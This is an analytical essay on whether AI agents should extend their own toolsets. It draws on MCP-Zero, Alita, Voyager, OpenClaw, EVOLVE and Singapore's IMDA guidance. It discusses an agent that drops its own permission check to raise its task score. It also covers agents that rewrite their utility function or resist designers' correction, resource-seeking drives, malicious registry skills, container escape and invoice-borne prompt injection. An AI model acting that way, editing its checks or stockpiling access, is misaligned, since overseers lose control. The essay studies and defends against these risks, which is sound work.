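Lin and colleagues call the ratchet irreversible, which is too strong for tools. They point out that a changed model is hard to restore exactly, but a tool is usually a file or a connection, and a simple program could remove any tool unused for 30 days. People also let access accumulate. In the procurement scenario, the company, not the agent, granted too much access at the outset and never reviewed it. Regularly removing unused tools would address the problem whether people or the agent manage the toolset, but it would not remove a dangerous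 tool that is used every day.

Self-reference is the most serious of the five. Suppose an agent can edit its own permission checks and keeps whichever version of itself completes more tasks. It completes 70% of tasks with a check that blocks unknown websites and 78% without it, so it keeps the version without the check. This can happen even if the agent has no wish to escape control, because the process removes whatever lowers the score. Lin and colleagues call this "optimizer-optimizee collapse". The system that does the improving is also the system being improved, so no part stays fixed to constrain the rest.

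One paper divides self-evolving agents into five modules and five stages, and rates 17 of the 25 combinations as facing critical threats with no effective defence. The 17 include all five combinations in which an agent redesigns its own structure. These ratings are judgements, and other experts might rate some combinations differently.

For toolsets, the argument from self-reference depends on a step from T to W. Adding a tool changes T, but the permission checks belong to W, and a developer can put W where the agent can't write to it. The agent might then install tools without changing any of the checks. Defenders of the fixed toolset reply that T and W are hard to keep apart in practice, because a tool that runs code or edits files may be able to reach the checks. This is true of careless designs. Whether a careful design can keep T and W apart is an engineering question that the argument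 from self-reference doesn't settle.

### Older arguments about rational agents

The suspicion that agents will acquire more than they need predates language models. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. His example is a robot built to play chess, which would play better with more computing power and with money to buy chess books and hire tutors. In his later version of the argument, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot breaks into computers and robs banks to get both.

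The reasoning applies to almost any goal, because more resources and better methods help with almost anything. Omohundro infers that sufficiently advanced systems will tend to improve themselves, acquire resources, protect themselves and guard their goals against change. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Software tools are useful for many goals, so on this argument an agent that can acquire them freely has a reason to collect more than its task requires.

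The fact that more resources would help a system doesn't mean it will take them, unless it pursues one goal with few competing concerns. A chess robot that also valued other people's property would not steal from the bank. Omohundro's qualification allows for this, and he wrote the paper partly to urge designers to build in such counterweights.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, mathematically examine one of these drives, an agent's tendency to preserve its goal. At each step, their agent chooses an action and the policy (a rule for choosing actions) it will follow next. In a second version, it chooses its next utility function, which scores outcomes between 0 and 1. The agent adds up future scores, multiplying their weight by a factor γ between 0 and 1 with each later step.

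Whether the ability is dangerous turns out to depend on how the agent evaluates its future:

| Type of agent | How it evaluates a change to itself | What it does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonistic** | By the utility function it will have afterwards | Gives itself a function that every outcome satisfies | It may care only about surviving |
| **Ignorant** | By its present function, as if its later choices would stay the same | Has no preference between changing and not changing | It damages itself by accident |
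| **Realistic** | By its present function, taking into account how it will act after the change | Makes only changes that leave its choices optimal by that function | It resists correction by its designers |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. For the hedonistic agent, typing the command is the best possible action, because it will then score 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the maximum, whatever happens on the board. The realistic agent doesn't type it, because it predicts that its later self would stop trying to win and evaluates that outcome with its current utility function.

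Defenders of a fixed toolset can cite both the ignorant agent and the realistic agent. Like the ignorant agent, a language model that installs a tool without foreseeing how it will affect the model's later behaviour could do harm without intending to. If the realistic agent resists changes that would make it worse at its goal, it may also resist a person who wants to take away a useful tool.

However, the main theorem supports the other side, because it shows that an agent can be free to modify itself and still make only harmless changes. A designer therefore need not penalise self-modification as such. But "harmless" means harmless according to the agent's initial utility function. If that function leaves out privacy, the agent could become very intrusive and the theorem would still hold. The proof also assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and knows what each modification will do.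 The theorems don't directly cover toolsets, because they assume a fixed set of actions in the world, and a new tool enlarges that set.

Neither paper includes tests of an agent, and today's agents differ considerably from the ones the papers describe. A language model has no explicit utility function to maximise, and its forecasts of its own behaviour can be wrong. Omohundro gives a reason to expect that agents will gain from extra access whatever their task is, and Everitt and colleagues show that the consequences depend on how the agent is designed. Experiments are needed to find out how often present-day agents seek more access than they need.

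### Mitchell and colleagues on full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, come to a similar position from ethics. The four of them work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and they want nobody to build them. Their scale, which they adapted from earlier work by Roucher and colleagues, shows what people give up at each level:

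| Term | What the model does | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple processor** | Produces output that doesn't affect the program's course | Everything | Nothing |
| **Router** | Chooses between paths in the program | How functions work | When they run |
| **Tool call** | Chooses a function and its inputs | What functions do | How they run |
| **Multi-step agent** | Decides whether to continue and with which step | Which functions exist | Which to use, when and how |
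| **Fully autonomous agent** | Writes and runs new code | Nothing | Everything |

On this scale, the last thing people control before full autonomy is which functions exist, which is close to controlling the toolset. The calculator agent that works alone all day, which is at L5 in the Levels of Autonomy framework, is therefore only a multi-step agent for Mitchell and colleagues, one level below the top, because people decided which functions it has.

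The boundary is less sharp than it appears in the table. A chat program that writes a few lines of code and runs them in a sandbox matches the last row but not the definition, because the sandbox is a predefined constraint. An agent that installs ready-made tools from a catalogue is also hard to classify, because it writes no code but its developer no longer decides which functions it has.

Mitchell and colleagues base their case on 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety, which they collected from product marketing, industry surveys, news reports and research. They find that greater autonomy increases the risk for nine of these values and brings both risks and benefits for the other five, which include efficiency and assistance to users.

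Their argument about security is the most relevant to tools. At the first four levels, developers control the code that an agent can access, so they can prevent certain breaches, for example by blocking communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can create breaches that its developers didn't foresee. They also argue that safety guardrails cover only what people thought of when they set them, while the agent can keep creating processes outside that range. Operations that are safe individually may also be harmful in combination.

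The paper finds "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents and many foreseeable harms. That goes further than its own analysis, in which assistance to users increases at every level of autonomy, including the highest. A more defensible conclusion would be that the benefits of moving to full autonomy don't justify the risks. But that requires weighing the two, and the paper has no measurements of either.

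Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm from 1980. By their account, computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people had to compare separate warning systems to discover the error. The case supports human checks before drastic action, but it is weak evidence about who should choose a system's tools, because those computers failed without acquiring any.

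Their proposal is less restrictive than the title might suggest. They favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control, and they accept that the right degree depends on the task. Their proposal would allow a multi-step agent that searches thousands of tools connected by people.

### The objection from unforeseen tasks

Nobody can list in advance every tool an agent will need. With a fixed toolset, the user who wants job adverts in her report has to stop and install a connector or do without them. If the agent works overnight, there may be nobody it can ask to install one.

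Defenders of the fixed toolset accept this drawback, including some loss of performance, but argue that a missing tool is a good kind of failure. The agent stops and reports what it lacks, so the user can see the problem, and nothing irreversible has happened. A bad tool may work perfectly for months while it sends data elsewhere. The six agencies therefore want agents to stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. Until standards mature, the agencies put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

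The agencies also recommend phased deployment, in which an agent begins with little access and autonomy, and people extend both as evaluations go well or withdraw them after failures. People can then use unforeseen tasks to decide which tool to add next. In the meantime, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They consider agents best suited to repetitive, well-defined work, where surprises should be fewer.

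This restriction is harder to accept than it sounds, because the same guidance describes agents as systems that can accomplish "underspecified objectives", and people can't foresee which tools those objectives will require. An organisation that follows the advice strictly gives up much of what distinguishes an agent from ordinary automation.

A fixed toolset can also undermine least privilege. An administrator who expects unforeseen needs and doesn't want hourly requests may give the agent far more than it needs from the start, such as an unrestricted browser and a command line. The procurement scenario began this way, with a company that wanted to reduce friction. Temporary credentials help, since a person can grant access for one job and let it lapse afterwards, but somebody still has to be available to grant it and attentive enough to refuse when they should.

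## The case for agents that find and build their own tools

Researchers build self-equipping agents because nobody can foresee every task when choosing a fixed toolset. They want the agent to get the tools it lacks by itself, either through tool discovery (finding an existing tool it wasn't given at the start) or tool creation (writing a new tool and keeping it for reuse).

### Why a list made in advance falls short

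*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), a review of research on agents that change themselves, describes a "long tail" of problems that an agent's designers did not foresee. Suppose a laboratory needs to read data files from an obsolete instrument once a year. No company would sell a connector for this, and no developer would spend a week writing one, but an agent that can write a small conversion program might finish the job in an afternoon. Each such task is rare, but a general-purpose agent may face a different one every day.

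Defenders of a fixed toolset reply that a missing tool is a safe kind of failure, because the agent stops and reports what it lacks. That requires the agent to notice the gap, and Xu and colleagues report that language models often don't. When a task is beyond their tools, the models tend to call tools that don't exist or make up the inputs, and they can fall into blind trial and error. This weakens the defenders' reply but doesn't settle the matter, because an agent that manages its own toolset also has to notice a gap before filling it.

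Long lists of tools also crowd the model's context, the text it can take in at once. According to *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025), the descriptions of the 26 tools on the MCP server for GitHub take up more than 4,600 tokens. Descriptions of the 2,797 tools that the paper collects from 308 servers take up about 248,000.

An agent sometimes learns that it needs a tool only midway through a task. If a user writes "Debug the file", software that picks the tool whose description best matches those words might choose one that reads files. The agent will also need to edit and run the code, but the user mentions neither. Fei and colleagues add that users and tool documentation use different words for the same thing, so a single search based on the user's request often misses the right tool.

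Finally, people have to maintain every connection they set up by hand, as services change their interfaces, new tools appear and old ones stop working. The official MCP repository listed 396 servers in late April 2025, 262 of them community contributions. A lot of useful code was never meant for agents, so somebody has to adapt it.

Arrangement (b), where the agent searches a large pool of tools that people have connected, already deals with crowded context. It also deals with needs that appear midway through a task, if the agent can search more than once. But it can't supply a tool that nobody has built or repair a connection that nobody has updated, so the case for letting an agent go beyond the tools people have chosen rests mostly on rare tasks and maintenance.

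Fei and colleagues also argue from principle that a predefined list of tools reduces the model to a passive selector, and that "true autonomous agents must retain authority over their capability acquisition". This argument will persuade only readers who already want agents to be autonomous in this sense. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that autonomy is a design decision. If they are right, a developer can withhold this authority without making the agent defective.

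### How MCP-Zero finds a tool

MCP-Zero is a method for tool discovery. The model starts without any tool descriptions, and an instruction tells it to ask when it can't solve a task with its own knowledge. Take a user who wants the agent to debug a file called `train.py`:

1. The model writes a structured request with two fields. The "server" field names the kind of platform or permission it needs, such as the file system. The "tool" field names an operation and its target, such as reading a file.
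2. Software turns each field into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It compares the server field with a description of every server, and also with a longer summary that a language model wrote beforehand. It keeps the better of the two matches and shortlists the closest servers.
3. Within those servers, it compares the tool field with the description of each tool and ranks the results.
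4. It adds the full definition of the best match, or of the best few, to the model's context.
5. The model uses the tool, or rewrites its request if the tool doesn't fit. If nothing suitable turns up, it falls back on what it knows.

Once the model has read the file, it can send a second request for a tool that edits code and a third for one that runs commands.

The ranking in step 3 combines the two similarities, *s*ₛ for the server and *s*ₜ for the tool:

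score = (*s*ₛ × *s*ₜ) × max(*s*ₛ, *s*ₜ)

The last factor favours a tool that matches very well on one count over one that matches fairly well on both. Suppose one candidate has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, and another has 0.7 and 0.7. Multiplying only the two similarities would put the second slightly ahead, at 0.49 to 0.48. With the last factor included, the first scores higher, at 0.384 to 0.343.

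Fei and colleagues describe the ideal request *r* as the one that tells the system most about which tool is right:

*r*\* = argmax [H(*T*\* | *s*) − H(*T*\* | *r*, *s*)]

Here *T*\* is the right tool or set of tools, *s* is the state of the conversation, and H measures uncertainty. If eight tools are equally likely to be right, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A request that narrows them to two leaves 1 bit, a gain of 2 bits. The formula describes what a perfect request would achieve. The model writes a request because it is instructed to, without calculating any of this.

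Searching in two stages also means fewer comparisons. With 308 servers and about nine tools on each, the software makes roughly 317 comparisons if it shortlists one server, instead of 2,797. But comparing lists of numbers takes little computation, so the more important benefit is that the model has less to read.

The score measures only how well texts match, not who wrote a tool or what else it does, and none of the five steps requires a person's approval. But MCP-Zero is less radical than the argument from principle suggests, because somebody has to build the index it searches. Fei and colleagues say this index can cover their whole collection, one field such as databases, or a company's in-house interfaces. If it covers only in-house interfaces, people still limit which tools the agent can find, and a defender of least privilege would have little to object to.

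### How Alita builds a tool

Alita, a research system from 2025, creates tools. It starts with very few: an agent that browses the web, and functions for spotting gaps, writing scripts and running them. Fei and colleagues summarise its method as searching the web for code, cloning (copying) repositories from GitHub, building environments for them and running the resulting programs. In more detail:

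1. The model reads the task together with a description of what the system can already do, and judges whether that is enough. This is a separate step because language models tend to overrate their abilities. If something is missing, the model outlines the tool it needs.
2. The web agent looks for open-source code that could help.
3. The model writes a script based on the outline and the code it found. It also writes one script to install the necessary software and another to clean up afterwards.
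4. Alita reads the repository's installation instructions and creates a new Conda environment, which is a separate set of software packages, so that the tool's requirements don't clash with those of other tools.
5. It runs the script, and the model corrects any errors. If the installation fails, Alita loosens the version requirements or tries a smaller set of packages. If that fails too, it discards the tool and logs the failure.
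6. If the script produces the expected result, Alita wraps it as an MCP tool and stores it for itself and other agents.

Steps 4 and 5 account for much of the difficulty. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call making new code executable "the actual bottleneck" in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of agents that improve themselves. They point to ToolMaker, a system that turns a method from a scientific paper into a tool an agent can call, by installing the method's dependencies and debugging it.

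Alita's results drew attention to the approach. *Phronix* (2026), which presents a more recent system of this kind, cites Alita's first-attempt score of 75.15% on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. But Alita's safeguards are weak. A Conda environment keeps packages apart, but it is not a sandbox, because it doesn't by itself stop a program from reading the user's files or sending them over the internet. Step 6 checks only that the tool works, so a script that collects job adverts correctly and also copies the user's passwords to a stranger would pass.

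### Voyager and LATM

Agents have been writing and keeping their own tools, as Alita does, since at least 2023. *Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft without human help and keeps a growing library of skills as code. *VoyagerVision* (2025) summarises the agent as three parts: a "curriculum" agent that proposes the next task based on the surroundings and the player's inventory, an "action" agent that writes a program to carry it out, and a "critic" agent that checks whether the task succeeded and, if not, gives feedback for another attempt. Programs that work go into the library, where later programs can call them. A program for making a pickaxe can use an earlier one for collecting wood, so the agent's abilities grow faster than if it wrote everything from scratch.

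*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), or LATM, divides the work between a tool maker and a tool user. The tool maker writes a Python function for a type of task and, according to Xu and colleagues, also generates test cases to verify it. The tool user then applies the function to each new instance. One model can fill both roles, but a developer could also use an expensive model to write the function once and a cheaper one to apply it repeatedly.

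A third model, the dispatcher, checks whether a stored tool fits each incoming task. If one does, the dispatcher passes the task and the tool to the tool user. Otherwise, it sets the task aside until enough similar ones have arrived to justify a new tool. This delay keeps the library from filling up with tools needed only once, but it also prevents LATM from helping with one-off problems, where the argument from rare tasks is strongest.

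### Searching first and building second

Fei and colleagues propose combining MCP-Zero with Alita. The agent would first search all available tools. If none fitted, it would build one using Alita's method and register it for others to find. For example, if a user wanted job adverts in her report and no connector existed, the agent would write a program to collect them, and the next agent with the same need would find that program by searching. Fei and colleagues call this a "virtuous loop" and present it as a direction for research rather than a working system.

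An agent benefits from searching for a tool before building one, because an existing tool may have had years of use and repair that a new script lacks. Searching first also limits the number of near-identical tools.

*Code2MCP* (2025) presents software that turns ordinary code repositories into MCP services. The paper tests whether two existing agent systems, RepoMaster and OpenAgents, can find, select and call these services. Few programs have an interface for agents, so automatic conversion could add tools far faster than people could by hand.

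Sharing also spreads mistakes. If an agent registers a faulty program in a common index, any agent that searches the index may use it, and its users won't know that the code was never read by a person. Fei and colleagues propose that the agent register a "freshly built tool for the community" but don't say who would check it.

### Tools for the task at hand and tools for later

Alita builds a tool when a task requires one, while Voyager explores and builds skills that it may not need later. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* distinguishes the two approaches and notes that exploration produces a wide range of skills but may lack precision. Ren and colleagues similarly distinguish tool creation that responds to an immediate need from creation driven by "open-ended curiosity". Their examples include ATLASS for the first, which writes a tool when the interfaces it has retrieved fail, and STELLA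 for the second, which looks for resources in fields such as bioinformatics and accumulates tools outside any fixed list of tasks.

An agent in a simulated world can explore easily, and its mistakes do no damage. Exploration is much harder to defend outside a game. When an agent builds a tool for a task, a person can check whether the task requires the access the tool gets, such as whether a report on hiring requires access to the company's email. A tool built out of curiosity has no task to justify its access, so the only way to apply the rule of least privilege is to give the tool no access until a need arises. Exploration also comes closest to the stockpiling of resources that Omohundro predicted.

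A weakness of need-driven creation is haste. The agent writes the tool in the middle of a job, with a user waiting, and may test it only on that job. A program that reads dates correctly in an American spreadsheet may swap the day and month in a British one.

An agent can also build tools after a task, from a record of what it did. *Phronix* does this by learning from complete runs, turning steps that always go the same way into executable tools and matters of judgement into skills. An agent that looks up expert knowledge to diagnose a slow program produces an answer, whereas Phronix also produces tools that the next job can reuse. Building tools afterwards helps with oversight, because nobody is waiting for the tool and there is time to test it or have a person look at it before it is used.

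### OpenClaw and Hermes

Two open-source agents brought these ideas from research into everyday use. OpenClaw, which the programmer Peter Steinberger first published in late 2025 under another name, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It gains abilities mainly through skills, which users can install from a public registry called ClawHub. The agent can also write its own skills and, if the user enables the registry for it, find and install new ones as it needs them.

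Hermes, from the AI company Nous Research, followed in early 2026 and relies more on building its own tools. After a difficult task, it can save the successful procedure as a skill and revise that skill if it later finds a better way. It therefore rewrites part of itself during ordinary use, so Lin and colleagues could use it to test whether attacks on self-evolving agents persist.

Both agents can ask the user before they run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). This gives the user a check on the agent's actions, but a user might approve every risky command without ever deciding which skills the agent should have. An agent that adds skills this way is at L5 on the scale of toolset levels, even if its task level is L4 because it stops for approval as it works. Both projects change quickly and let users adjust these settings, so an agent's level depends on its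 version and configuration.

Even a skill that contains only text can matter, because an agent with a command line can already do almost anything on the computer. A page of instructions may be enough to make it do something new.

### Validation, registration and monitoring

Supporters of self-managed toolsets accept that a new tool may be unsafe, so they say an agent should test each one before keeping it, register it through a fixed procedure and monitor how it performs. Ren and colleagues describe repeated testing and repair as gatekeeping, because an unreliable tool in the library can do harm every time the agent retrieves it.

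They write the general rule for an agent that modifies itself as

Σₜ₊₁ = Σ̃ₜ₊₁ if V(Σ̃ₜ₊₁) = 1, and Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ otherwise

where Σ is all the software around the model (prompts, memory, tools and control logic), Σ̃ is a proposed new version, and V is a verifier. The verifier can include tests of the new function, tests that the old functions still work, and safety checks. If the proposed version fails, the agent keeps the old one.

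This directly answers the argument from self-reference, in which an agent drops a safety check because doing so raises its score. If the verifier V rejects any version that lacks the check, the higher score makes no difference. The answer works only if the agent can't rewrite V. Ren and colleagues describe systems in which the procedure for making improvements is part of Σ, so a designer would have to keep V outside Σ.

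A verifier can also catch only the errors it tests for. In LATM, one model writes both the function and its tests, so a misunderstanding can end up in both. Suppose it writes a function that averages temperatures over several days but doesn't handle missing readings from failed sensors. Its tests probably won't include a missing reading either. STELLA reduces this problem by having a separate critic agent assess intermediate results, though two agents that run on the same model may miss the same errors.

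As an example of registration, Ren and colleagues cite AgentOrchestra, which works out what a new tool is for, validates it and formally registers it before it enters the active pool. Such a register is mainly meant to keep the toolset in order, but it would also make supervision easier. A company could have a person approve new tools at registration, which would lower the toolset level from L5 to L4 without changing anything else about the agent. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* treats full autonomy as the ultimate goal but suggests that a human expert could correct or validate new tools in the meantime.

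Monitoring continues after an agent starts using a tool. The same survey describes ToolMem, which lets an agent record its tools' strengths and weaknesses and consult the record when choosing a tool. This should gradually push out tools that give poor results. It won't stop the capability ratchet, because a tool that gives good results but leaks data will still have a good record.

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could modify its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues report that Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote their survey, later objected that EURISKO's success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules by hand. They consider reliable internal evaluation an unsolved problem in modern agents too.

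### When more tools make an agent worse

In their survey, Ren and colleagues warn that developers must ensure new tools are validated, documented and integrated, or else "tool growth can increase brittleness rather than autonomy". *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* says that a newly generated tool is often "a brittle script, not a reliable function", and lists automated verification and sandboxing among the critical areas for future research.

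One problem is that an agent with hundreds or thousands of tools has more chances to pick the wrong one, which *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* calls the "curse of abundance". An agent that builds its own tools to escape a crowded list can end up creating another, full of similar names and hastily written descriptions.

Errors also compound when tools build on one another, as they do in Voyager's library. Suppose each of five stored tools works 95% of the time and their failures are independent. A new tool that needs all five will work about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), even if its own code is perfect. When it fails, the agent has to find out which of the five failed, and it may repair the wrong one.

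Validation can prevent much of this, but it brings back some of the work that self-management was supposed to save. Tests also need maintenance. A tool that passed in March may break in June because an outside service has changed its interface, and an agent with 200 tools has 200 sets of tests to rerun. The agent can rerun them itself, but deciding what they should cover is harder to delegate, especially for harms that don't show up in the results.

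## The case for letting agents extend their toolset within set limits

Supporters of self-managed toolsets mostly want an agent to have the right tool when it finds it needs one. Opponents mostly fear tools from unvetted sources, permissions wider than the task requires, and safeguards that the agent can edit. The middle view is that people can limit each of these dangers separately and let the agent choose freely within those limits. For example, an agent that picks a currency converter from 300 vetted, read-only tools has most of the flexibility with little of the risk.

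This works best when a tool's benefit and danger come from different features. But a payment connector, for example, is both useful and dangerous because it can move money. The middle view leaves such tools to a person, so one agent can have a toolset level of L5 for harmless tools and L4 or lower for the rest.

### Where tools come from and who admits them

A vetted catalogue stops an agent from picking up a stranger's program just because its description sounds right. ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, shows the danger of an unvetted source. According to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) on deploying OpenClaw, the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some posed as YouTube downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and carried a program that steals data from Apple computers.

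IMDA would trust a skill if anyone can inspect its source code, if a known publisher maintains it, or if it has a verifiable record of how it was built. It treats a skill as riskier if nobody has maintained it recently or if it requests permissions that don't fit its purpose.

A catalogue can still include tools that were approved by mistake or that changed after approval. Approving only one version of a tool helps with later changes, but only if the code runs on the company's own machines.

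The agent can ask a person for approval to use tools outside the catalogue. IMDA describes how Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, makes the user confirm that she trusts an MCP server the first time it connects. CodeBuddy's permission to edit files ends with the session, but its permission to run a shell command holds for that project or command. If a previously allowed command comes back in a suspicious form, CodeBuddy can ask her again.

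If users must approve an agent's tools, they can reject those they don't want, but they may still approve a tool they misunderstand or a request they haven't read. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens. There may also be nobody available to give approval. IMDA advises organisations to deny an action by default if the supervisor can't be reached, or if the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers.

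### What a new tool may do, and for how long

A permission ceiling is a set of permissions, *C*, that no added tool may exceed. If a tool asks for the permissions *R*, it receives only those that are also in *C*:

granted permissions = *R* ∩ *C*

If the ceiling allows only reading, a tool that requests permission to read and send files can only read them. The agent could add a hundred tools without its permissions exceeding *C*, which removes much of the worry about accumulation. IMDA's rule of thumb is that a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than she has herself.

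Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, limits the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent can use and the most it can transfer in total. The maximum is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that exceed it.

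A ceiling doesn't prevent harm that stays within it. A payroll agent, for example, might still pay the wrong people while keeping the total plausible. A ceiling can also allow dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading private files and posting to a public website. A well-designed ceiling therefore also lists permissions that the agent may not hold at the same time.

A sandbox trial catches tools that don't work and tools that misbehave immediately, such as a file converter that tries to contact an unknown server. It won't catch a tool programmed to behave well for the first month. IMDA also warns that containers, a common way to sandbox a program, share parts of the operating system with the host machine, and that programs can escape from them. It recommends restricting the network as well and attempting forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions hold.

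An expiry rule makes a tool or its credentials lapse after a set time unless somebody renews them. This counters the capability ratchet, in which an agent's library only grows. IMDA recommends short-lived credentials that a separate service inserts into each request, so the agent never holds the real password. Expiry limits how long a bad tool can operate, but it can't recover data the tool has already sent. It also won't remove a dangerous tool that people renew out of habit, unless each renewal requires a new check.

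### What the agent may never change

The agent also needs a list of things it may never change, including its permissions, logs and off-switch. IMDA adds the rules on outgoing network traffic and wants all such safeguards in a separate layer of software that the agent can neither access nor modify. It says that an agent that can disable its own logging "is not contained". By default, OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so IMDA tells users to move them.

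The list should also include the other limits: the catalogue, the ceiling, the tests in the trial and the expiry dates. An agent that can add entries to its own catalogue, for example, is effectively choosing from open sources.

The middle view therefore answers the argument from self-reference by letting the agent change its tools but not the software that checks them. But the list doesn't prevent harm that the safeguards allow. A log that the agent can't edit will record a bad payment, but somebody still has to read it.

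### Admission procedures

These limits need to be applied to a new tool in a set order, and Ren and colleagues give one in their account of AgentOrchestra. *AgentOrchestra* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which a planning agent divides a task among specialised agents, one of which makes tools.

1. **Intent.** The tool-making agent works out what the task requires and searches the existing tools by meaning. It writes a new one only if it finds a gap.
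2. **Validation.** The system checks the new tool before accepting it.
3. **Registration.** The system produces a plain description of the tool, a definition that a language model can use to call it, and a list of the types of input it accepts. It also keeps a history of versions, so that it can return to an earlier one if a change goes wrong.
4. **Entry into the active pool.** Agents can now find the tool by searching and call it.

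Zhang and colleagues tested how well the system solves problems. How much access a new tool should get is a separate decision. On the middle view, that decision fits most naturally between validation and registration, when the tool has been tested but no other agent relies on it yet. A company could apply its access ceiling at that point and ask a person to approve any tool that needs more.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, examine validation more closely. Their system, EVOLVE, writes guardrail tools, which are small programs that inspect what an agent is about to do and report whether it looks risky. In one test, a user asked OpenClaw to send five dollars to an account address stored in a notepad, and EVOLVE blocked the transfer because nobody had verified the account. A new guardrail tool goes through these steps:

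1. A language model reads the request and the agent's planned actions, identifies the risk, and writes a tool if one is needed.
2. The system looks for an existing tool that deals with the same kind of risk. If it finds a close match, it merges the two.
3. It runs the tool in a container. Where no container is available, a language model simulates the run instead.
4. An auditor, which is also a language model, checks the code for ten known types of security flaw, such as writing sensitive information into a log.
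5. If the tool fails, the auditor repairs it and checks it again, for up to three rounds. EVOLVE adds tools that pass to its library and discards the rest.

Because merging comes before the audit, an old tool has to pass the audit again whenever new code goes into it. This is sensible, since otherwise a simple tool could pass once and then gain code that nobody had checked.

The results suggest that an audit of this kind is necessary. With two of the language models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, over 20% of new tools on average had a security flaw, although the models had instructions to avoid these flaws. Among DeepSeek's tools for programming tasks, the audit reduced the share with a flaw from about 45% to 8%.

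Those percentages come from a language model's judgement, so Yang and colleagues asked four security researchers to inspect samples of the tools without seeing the model's verdicts. The researchers found flaws in 86 of 360 tools from before the repairs and 26 of 360 from after. The model had also flagged 20 of those 26, so if EVOLVE discarded every tool the model still flagged, six flawed tools from the second sample would reach the library.

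That is a good result, but guardrail tools are an easy case. Each one takes two pieces of text and returns true or false, whereas a tool that holds a password or writes to a database can fail in more ways. None of the ten types of flaw covers a tool that works as intended but has too much access. The auditor also runs on the same underlying model as the tool's author, so it may overlook the same mistakes.

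### Singapore's limits at the design stage

Version 1.5 of Singapore's governance framework, published in May 2026, asks organisations to set limits while they are still designing an agent. IMDA names three things to limit:

- **Tools and systems.** The agent gets only what its task needs. For example, a programming assistant that already has up-to-date software documentation may not need a general web search.
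- **Autonomy.** For routine processes, the agent follows a fixed procedure and doesn't invent its own.
- **Area of impact.** The organisation can take a faulty agent offline, and it runs risky work, such as executing code, in a closed environment.

IMDA prefers limits enforced by ordinary software over instructions in a prompt. Where only a less reliable limit is possible, the organisation should add monitoring or human review. It then has to decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk.

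These limits suit a fixed toolset as well as one that an agent extends. For instance, IMDA recommends a list of trusted MCP servers, but either a person or the agent could connect a server on the list.

One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can decide what to leave to an agent. Dayos, a business automation company, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It rated each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10%, which includes any change to permissions. Dayos reports lower licensing costs, but the case study includes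 no error rates.

OpenClaw is a harder case because it starts with few limits. By default it has the privileges of the user account that installed it, so it can open any file that user can, including stored passwords and keys. In late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over 100 of them rated "high" severity.

IMDA therefore advises against using the open-source version in critical systems or on a computer that holds sensitive data. It recommends several agents with narrow roles, such as one for the calendar and another for programming, rather than one agent with access to everything. All outgoing traffic should pass through a proxy, a program that controls which services the agent can contact. A human should approve payments, deletion of critical data and messages sent on an organisation's behalf. Users should also test that the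 approval step works, for example by asking OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and checking that it shows a preview and waits for approval.

The advice draws on the experience of public agencies and companies such as Grab and Microsoft, so it is expert judgement, much like the guidance from the six cyber agencies. IMDA acknowledges that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful. It doesn't forbid users to grant this access, but it wants them to do so deliberately rather than by overlooking the default settings.

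### An invoice agent asks for three tools

Suppose a company has an agent that compares suppliers' invoices with its purchase orders and lists the ones that are ready to pay. The agent's ceiling allows it to read invoices and orders, write to its own folder, and draft payments to suppliers already on file. It may not release payments or send documents outside the company. The company's rules for new tools are:

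1. The agent can add a tool from the catalogue by itself if the tool stays under the ceiling and doesn't touch money.
2. Any other ready-made tool needs the finance manager's approval.
3. Code that the agent wrote stays in a sandbox, without passwords or a network connection, until it has passed tests and a person has read it.
4. Every added tool lapses after 30 days unless somebody renews it.
5. The agent can't change the catalogue, the ceiling, the list of suppliers, the logs, the off-switch or these rules.

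Some suppliers send scanned invoices, which the agent can't read. The catalogue has two tools that can read them, one that runs on the company's own machines and one that uploads each page to an outside service. The second would exceed the agent's set limits, so the agent installs the first without asking anyone. A scanned invoice may still contain text meant to manipulate the agent, such as a false notice that the supplier has a new bank account, and the limits on payments have to guard against that.

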